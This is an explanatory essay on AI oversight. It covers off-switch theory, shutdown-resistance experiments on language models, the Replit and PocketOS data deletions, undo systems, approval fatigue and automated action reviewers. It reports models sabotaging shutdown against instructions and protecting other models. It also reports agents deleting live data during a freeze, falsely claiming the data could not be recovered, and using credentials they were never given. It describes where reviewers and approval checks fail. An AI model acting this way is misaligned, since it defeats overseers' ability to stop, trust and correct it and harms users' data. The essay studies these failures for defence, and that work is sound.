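Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that robots should sometimes disobey. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, and a robot that acts on those preferences can always do better than one that follows the orders literally. The researchers suggested that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

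That is reasonable if the robot understands the person well. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents cases in which it doesn't, because programmers have made errors in specifying the goals it considers possible. Such errors can remove the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command, even though people most need an off switch when programmers have made a mistake. Carey argued for systems whose obedience requires programmers to get less right, such as one small module that engineers can verify.

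Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small rate of misleading answers can remove an AI's incentive to ask a human before acting. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel, and believes the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5, because it avoids the one-in-ten chance of booking a hotel she would dislike. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant does better on average by not asking. People do give misleading answers, sometimes because they deceive themselves.

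Neth grants that an assistant in this position is rational not to ask, given its starting beliefs, but those beliefs may be strange. The game was supposed to spare designers the very hard job of writing down exactly what people want. If deference depends on the assistant's starting beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that some systems may not value information at all. For example, a system that gives special weight to the worst case can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it.

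A system may not defer even to a perfectly rational human if the two know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files, which works with either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. The assistant knows which version the code works with, but only the user knows which version she runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

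| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system should refuse, since running the code would be worth −1 to her on average. A user with the new system should approve, for an average of 2. Overall, always asking is worth 1. The pair can raise this to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style code without asking, since that can't do much damage, and asks only about new-style code. The best policy therefore runs code without asking the user half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and the assistant has no aims of its own.

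If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could safely make every decision. Partial improvements are less reliable, and Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information can sometimes make the assistant defer less. The information an overseer has therefore affects both her own judgment and how much reason the system has to consult her.

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that nobody yet knows how to build such a system reliably. The outlook is worse without that assumption. The theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, suggest that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when this means giving up something they value.

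Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the pessimists overstate the difficulty. He argues that Thornley's result describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to. In the same way, an agent that cares at all about people's preferences should take an urgent request to shut down seriously, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous.

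The worked example supports him when the stakes are high. Suppose the robot in the 0.99 row learns from the human's alarm that the bad outcome has a value of −1,000 instead of −20. Acting now has an expected value of −0.1, and deferring is better unless the human errs almost half the time. The reply helps much less with ordinary stops. Someone who tells an agent to leave her inbox alone is not signalling a disaster, and an agent confident of its sorting could reasonably attribute her message to a misunderstanding. The reply also relies on the agent caring about human preferences, an assumption that *Corrigibility Transformation* disputes. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment and still care enough to heed an emphatic warning.

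Other researchers have tried to make deference independent of what the system believes about human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference and a working off switch goals of the system, ranked separately from its task, and proves that this is enough in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. Another method trains systems to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. Thorstad objects that this can make a system worse at its task. In a simple game where pressing a button gives more time to collect coins, such a system chooses the longer run only half the time, however many extra coins it could collect. Whether the safety is worth the lost performance depends partly on how often real systems resist being stopped.

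### Shutdown tests of language models

Researchers have to observe what a language model does, because it doesn't come with a table of values or a stated probability that its action is good. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked on a simple task and learned partway through that a shutdown was coming. Several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to.

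Resistance to shutdown varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown. An instruction in the user's message to allow it cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), where a company would normally put such a rule.

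A team at Google DeepMind had examined a similar set-up in 2025. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the resistance to conflicting orders from the user, who had told the model both to finish the maths problems and to let itself be shut down. When the team stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 trials, and two OpenAI models complied in all 500 of theirs. They still complied when told that a newer model would replace them, and all three complied when the shutdown request came after the task was finished. The team concluded that the test gives little evidence of a survival drive and more evidence of accident risk, in which unclear instructions lead to unintended harm.

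Schlatter and colleagues also point to the unfinished task, so the two groups disagree mainly about what this cause implies. A commenter on the DeepMind write-up argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what theorists had predicted. On this view, the models took into account that staying on would help, but a clear instruction outweighed that benefit, and it may not do so when tasks are longer and more ambitious. Another commenter replied that reasoning about one task is not evidence of a general tendency to stay on.

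An overseer who needs the system to stop has the same immediate problem whether the obstacle is a survival drive or an unfinished list of maths problems, but the cause affects the remedy. If the cause is ambiguity, clearer instructions will help, as they clearly did here. But the DeepMind team found that Schlatter and colleagues' clarified wording worked less well than its own, and it didn't claim that its own would work in other settings. A stop that depends on choosing the right wording in advance is a weak safeguard, as the OpenClaw user found with her inbox.

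The tests also have limits that may make resistance look more worrying than it is. Thorstad notes that nothing harmful would have followed if a model had kept running, that Schlatter and colleagues used a single kind of task, and that most of the resistance that persisted under clear instructions came from one model. The situation was also artificial, and Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. All the models named here date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

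Researchers at the University of California have since tested whether models act to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) reported that the models sometimes did, and more often when they knew that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human patterns of protecting others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If the behaviour carries over to real work, a company that relies on one model to shut down another would also have to test whether the first model would do it.

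## Actions that stopping does not undo

A stop command can work and still come too late, because it prevents only actions the agent has not yet taken. Killing the OpenClaw agent's processes, for example, did not bring back the emails it had already removed from the inbox. The last condition for successful intervention is that the harm is still avoidable, which depends on what the agent did before the overseer acted and on whether anyone can reverse it.

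### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing and need no undoing. The others fall into three classes, illustrated here with the research-group leader's correspondence agent:

| Class | What the agent does | What remains after the best remedy |
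|---|---|---|
| Reversible: an exact inverse exists | Moves a message to the wrong folder | Nothing |
| Compensable: no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Books a hotel for the wrong week | A cancellation fee |
| Irreversible: no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one | Forwards a confidential reference letter to the candidate | The candidate has read it |

Whether an action is reversible, compensable or irreversible depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup and irreversible if it was the only copy. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) treat emails as irreversible in *Atomix*, a system for managing what agents do to the outside world. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not the reference letter,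 so software that classifies actions by tool ("send email") will misclassify some of them.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action the user doesn't want, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating for it. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, it means that a more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't recall a delivered email any better than a weak one can. To make the remaining mistakes easier to compensate for, the tools have to change, for example by adding a cancellation option to a booking service.

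### Stopping halfway

Suppose an agent is raising 10,000 prices in a shop's database by 3%. The manager realises the rise was a mistake and stops the agent after 6,000. If it had finished, she could have divided every price by 1.03. Now she needs to know which 6,000 it changed. If she divides them all, the other 4,000 end up about 3% too low. Restarting the job and then reversing it doesn't work either, because the first 6,000 prices would go up twice, by a total of 6.09%.

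The standard solution in databases is the transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent had made all 10,000 changes in one transaction, stopping it halfway would have left every price as it was. But agents often work across services that share no transaction. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then fails to book a car. An overseer who stops the agent at that point has paid for part of a trip and still has to find another car or cancel the rest herself.

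### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs, had declared a freeze on all changes. By SaaStr's count, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), it later said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty and had run commands without authorisation.

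A stop button would probably not have saved the data, because the freeze was already an order to stop and Lemkin seems to have found out about the deletion afterwards. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he wondered whether Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now".

The agent wrote to Lemkin that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every version. Both statements were wrong, and the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as reversing "any database changes". SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had little basis for its answer.

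The deletion was therefore reversible, but Lemkin could easily have given up on the data because he relied on the agent for information about recovery. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, he had the causal power to undo the damage but nearly lacked the epistemic access he needed to use it. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes within days. The most important was to separate the development database from the live one, since Lemkin's app had used a single database for both. Replit also improved rollback, gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that users still could not enforce a freeze.

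Separating the databases helps even when the agent ignores instructions. Replit says that for most apps, the agent can now view live data only through a read-only copy. Owners can also restore a live database to an earlier moment, up to 7 or 28 days back depending on their plan. Replit's *Data recovery* warns that this doesn't restore the app's code, so a user who reverses only one may end up with code that doesn't match the data.

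### An undo that agents could bypass

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its data in April 2026 even though its hosting provider, Railway, had an undo function. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

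*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, explained that people who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent had used the API, the interface for programs, where deletion was immediate. Railway had built the undo for people using the dashboard, which agents mostly don't use. Railway knew about the gap. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

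PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. When people arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

Railway eventually recovered all the data and announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours. The recovery came too late for the people at the rental counters. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether he would get the data back. Harm can continue until the recovery is complete, so the time needed to undo an action matters as well as the time needed to stop it.

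### Checking afterwards

Where stopping an agent often comes too late and approving every action takes too much work, a third option is to let the agent act, check the result and reverse it if necessary. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this with language-model agents in *GoEX*. They call it "post-facto validation" and argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to read the code that will produce it. Their prototype, GoEX, runs a model's proposed actions and tries to make each one reversible or limit the damage it can do.

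Suppose a user asks GoEX to remove inactive customers from a database. GoEX first identifies the service involved and releases only the credentials for that service. The model then writes a deletion command and a command to undo it. GoEX tests both in an isolated environment, on a miniature database the model has generated, to check that the second command reverses the first. It then shows the user the test result. After the deletion runs on the real database, the user either keeps the change or orders the undo.

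GoEX also offers a safer method, which is to hold a database transaction open until the user decides. The database can then guarantee a return to the earlier state, but other people may have to wait for the transaction to finish. They can keep working if the model writes an undo instead, but that undo may fail. For files, GoEX can use Git, which programmers use to keep old copies of their code.

Web services are harder because GoEX can't copy them for a test. If it has no undo on record for a particular call, it prompts the model to write one and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once", but even one failure does harm if the call sends a confidential letter. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the agent to calls for which they have supplied an undo. For actions with no undo, GoEX limits the possible damage, for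 example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

Patil and colleagues accept that results are not always the right thing to check. They write that tasting a cake tells you more than reading the recipe, but that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Checking the result would have missed the shortcut that the biologists' agent took with a single fly, and an undo doesn't help when nobody notices the fault.

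### From database sagas to agents

The idea of pairing each action with a remedy comes from database research. A transaction that lasts for hours can hold up others who need the same data. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a "saga" of short ones, each with a compensating transaction that reverses its effects. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

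The programmer of an ordinary travel website can write the compensations in advance because the steps are known, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. SagaLLM, a 2025 system, has a language model write both the plan and the compensations. Perera and colleagues object that the model can get the compensations wrong, and that unexpected events can leave it stuck in replanning that takes a lot of computation. Their system, RAC, logs every tool call and looks up the matching compensation, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally reverses the logged actions in order. On complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times more efficient than recovery led by a language model, in both time and the amount of text processed.

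If RAC finds no remedy for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is dangerous because an irreversible action has no remedy, so RAC would treat it as if it changed nothing.

Atomix handles irreversible actions by delaying them. In a travel booking, it lets the agent reserve the flight and hotel immediately but holds the confirmation email until the whole booking has succeeded. In one test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. Mohammadi and colleagues also made 30% of tool calls fail during customer-service tasks. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of tasks without leaving unwanted side effects, compared with 7% or less for most alternatives. One simpler method, which restores a saved checkpoint and replays the work, did about as well at 53%, but it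 can't hold back an email.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the delay to a whole task. The agent works on a private copy of the files, and Cordon holds outgoing messages until it has checked everything together. This can catch problems that are invisible in any single step, such as when an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises it and posts the summary to a team channel. In 45 workflows with such risks, an unprotected agent broke the rules every time. Existing kinds of defence caught 14 cases before the damage was done, and Cordon caught all 45. It could undo local changes in about 4 milliseconds.

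Both systems bring back the gate, but they apply it to a group of actions instead of each one. This works well when the messages come at the end of the task, but less well when the agent has to ask a supplier for a quote and needs the answer before it can continue.

Being able to undo actions can also make an agent more effective. Stratus, an agent that repairs faulty computer systems, keeps a stack of its actions and reverses them when a repair makes things worse. In *SREGym* (2026), a test of such agents, Stratus running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest repair rate, 78.5%, which the paper attributes to its ability to undo and retry. The same agent with a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest success rates in the test, so being able to undo actions didn't make up for poor judgement.

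Rollback can also cause new damage. If software restores an agent's memory to a point before it paid a bill, the agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments on five frameworks that produced double payments this way. Sometimes the software can't determine whether there is anything to undo. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that if the connection drops just after an agent sends a payment, the outcome stays unknown unless the payment service offers a way to check. Issuing a refund without knowing the outcome could return money that was never paid.

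Most results so far come from controlled tests, and few researchers work on the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run and retain memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) note that researchers often evaluate recovery only in environments they can reset. They argue that developers should let agents do more only where there is evidence of safe recovery.

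### What an undo cannot reach

Restoring a database doesn't undo what other people did in the meantime. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of an undo, but someone may already have read the message and acted on it. If an agent posts a password in a public channel, deleting the post leaves any copies intact. The useful remedy is to change the password, but a leaked medical record has no equivalent remedy.

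People also disagree about what a good recovery is. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to compare plans for cleaning up after an agent. Agreement between pairs of raters was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted fixes to thorough ones. An agent that used these preferences to choose its recovery plan beat an unaided one by 120 Elo points, or about two comparisons in three. However, the study assumes that something has already detected the harm.

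Keeping old versions takes storage and computing time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that saving an agent's state takes more resources as the agent works with more text. Saving less often uses fewer resources, but each rollback then discards more good work. If several people or agents share a database, restoring yesterday's version also erases what the others did today.

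Finally, most undo functions expire. Suppose the research-group leader's agent deletes files at a steady rate, and she reviews the deletions once a week. With a 48-hour undo window, she can recover only the files deleted in the last two days, or about 29% of the week's total. To recover all of them, she needs a window at least as long as the time between reviews plus the time each review takes, which is eight days if a review takes a day. A 28-day window would be more than enough for her, but too short for a company that notices missing records only when it prepares its quarterly accounts.

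## Approval prompts and automated reviewers

An approval prompt is a request that an agent shows its user before it takes an action. The agent waits for the answer, so the user can block a harmful action instead of having to undo it. This applies the gate of the classic models to each step of the agent's work. But the safeguard works only if the user judges every request, and agents make a great many requests.

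Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's coding agent originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command. Some users face hundreds of prompts in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined reports of agents damaging users' files. At 30 seconds each, answering 200 prompts takes an hour and forty minutes.

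### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a formula for this kind of limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and on the interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to deal with it:

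fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, its operator can attend to five others while it works. Fan-out is therefore 10/2 + 1, or 6.

Suppose the research-group leader's correspondence agent works for 60 seconds between prompts, and she takes 30 seconds to read and answer each one. Her fan-out is 3, so three such agents would fill her day. If she takes 2 minutes over each prompt, her fan-out drops to 1.5, and a single agent uses two-thirds of her time. If she clicks "approve" after 3 seconds, her fan-out rises to 21. Careless approval looks like a huge gain because the formula counts the agents she can keep busy but not the bad actions she would catch.

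Even as a measure of workload, the formula is optimistic. Olsen and Goodrich note that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, since the operator has to remember what each one was doing. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimate how many robots one operator can manage. Their model separates the time a robot can work unaided from the time its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the fewer robots the operator manages in practice.

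### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent instead presented plans for whole tasks, users rejected 39% of them.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 99 prompts in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands. The contrast with plans suggests that users push back when asked about the approach as a whole. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous plan.

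Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering similar requests over and over. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. How closely participants examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and how much time they had. Repeated approval may only reflect fatigue, so Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat it as a stable preference, which is what a "don't ask again" button does.

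Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits among users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A sizable minority let it run any command that begins with "python" without asking, which permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

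*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of damage. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the user had seen a prompt that displayed a command but not its effect on the files. The collection contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often either situation leads to damage.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, this had risen to over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. A turn is the stretch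 of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people no longer approving each step but watching for trouble instead. In the terms of the classic models, they move from a gate to a switch. The product's default settings may explain part of the change, because at the time they required every beginner to approve actions one by one.

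The study counts interruptions but doesn't measure how much harm they prevented. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of the corrections may have averted damage, but the figures don't show how many interruptions came too late. Watching also seems to replace other checks instead of adding to them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that approval requests got less careful review from developers who watch the output and interrupt when needed. Only 20% of developers kept logs of the agent's actions or audited them.

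Claude Code often stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. When the agent asks, the user doesn't have to notice the problem first. But, as in the off-switch game, an agent that is confident and wrong has no reason to ask. Anthropic cautions that the agent may also stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

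Human involvement is also lower in complex tasks, which are harder to supervise. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because the model used to estimate them sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require a human to approve every action, and should focus instead on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The company sells the agent and gains from fewer interruptions, but the data on prompts support its advice against requiring approval for every action. The standard it proposes instead is harder to apply, because counting interruptions doesn't test whether people were able to monitor the agent and intervene.

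### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people judge approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

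The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that judges an action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that it had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
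| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the reviewer would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer also caught, but just 5% of the 116 it missed, presumably because some commands are hard for both to recognise. At their average rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six.

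The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. That fits approval fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Fatigue explains only part of this, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If they had all kept blocking commands at the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143 and still let 874 through. The testers may also have brought the habit of approving from their own work, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. After a run of routine prompts, they may not have expected a dangerous one, or they may have read the command without understanding its effect. Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate for them, so the results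 don't distinguish testers who didn't recognise the danger from those who were reluctant to refuse.

### Better prompts and fewer prompts

What a prompt displays makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

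Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
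| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the fourth prompt told reviewers that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance.

The reviewers with fuller prompts refused more safe requests too, but they were better at telling faulty actions from sound ones. The measure of this ability, d′, was about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the fourth design. Twelve decisions are too few to cause much fatigue, yet people who had only the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

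The better prompt took twice as long to answer, 33 seconds instead of 16. If an agent works for a minute between requests, the extra reading cuts fan-out from 4.7 to 2.8. Users who already skip the shorter prompts are unlikely to welcome the longer ones unless they get far fewer of them.

Fewer prompts may not be enough to improve judgment, though. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven out-of-scope ones, for the participants to decide.

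The first group approved 40% of the out-of-scope actions. The second group did no better, approving 46%, even though most of its prompts concerned things nobody had asked for. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. More than four in five people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might well welcome. Far fewer let it announce publicly that the user was travelling (21% in the first group and 30% in the second).

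### Handing the prompts to a model

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer the option of having a model answer most approval prompts. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). Fixed rules allow the simplest actions without the reviewer's approval. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, where the developer can inspect and reverse the changes later. The developer's own permission rules still apply, except any broad enough to let arbitrary code run.

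Other actions, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a fast filter. The reviewing model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when unsure. Most actions pass and run immediately.

If the filter flags an action, the model rereads the same material, this time reasoning step by step. It checks the action against more than twenty kinds of forbidden behaviour, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user has authorised. If the agent tries to delete a group of branches from the shared server, the reviewer should block the deletion, because the developer may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

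At both stages, the model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. The user hears about it only if the agent asks or keeps running into blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present. A few actions, such as deleting certain critical folders, never get automatic approval in any mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

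OpenAI's Auto-review works in a similar way. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what they can affect, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would have prompted the user without Auto-review. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

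If each action takes 5 seconds and each answer takes 30, that change raises fan-out from about 3 to more than 500. Nobody can really supervise 500 agents. The formula counts only the requests that reach a person, so it leaves out dangerous actions that the automated reviewer wrongly approves, which take none of the person's time.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, which it calls overeager actions. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the reasoning stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but the reviewer then missed 17% of the overeager ones. That 17% is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

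What these rates mean in practice depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

Even with the reasoning stage, about five in six blocks would stop harmless actions, so sending every block to the user would bring back approval fatigue. Returning the block to the agent avoids this, and the agent usually needs only one more attempt. But the user may never learn that the agent tried something dangerous.

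If dangerous actions were ten times as common, about two-thirds of the blocks would be correct, but 17 dangerous actions would get through instead of fewer than two. A low error rate per action therefore protects people less when they run agents for longer or on riskier work.

### Permission that nobody spelled out

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for consent. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the reviewer may wrongly treat this as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

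An independent test found much higher error rates when requests were vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. One instruction was to delete old experiment files, but it didn't specify whose. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the intended scope. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of those its own agent proposed, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%.

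These figures partly reflect the test itself, because 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agents had read. The researchers then added a sentence stating the scope, for example that the agent could delete only one person's files from one project, and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's reviewer now missed 8%, Qwen Code's 20% and Codex's 20% to 26%. The reviewers also wrongly blocked actions less often. Stronger reviewer models had not solved the problem without the added sentence.

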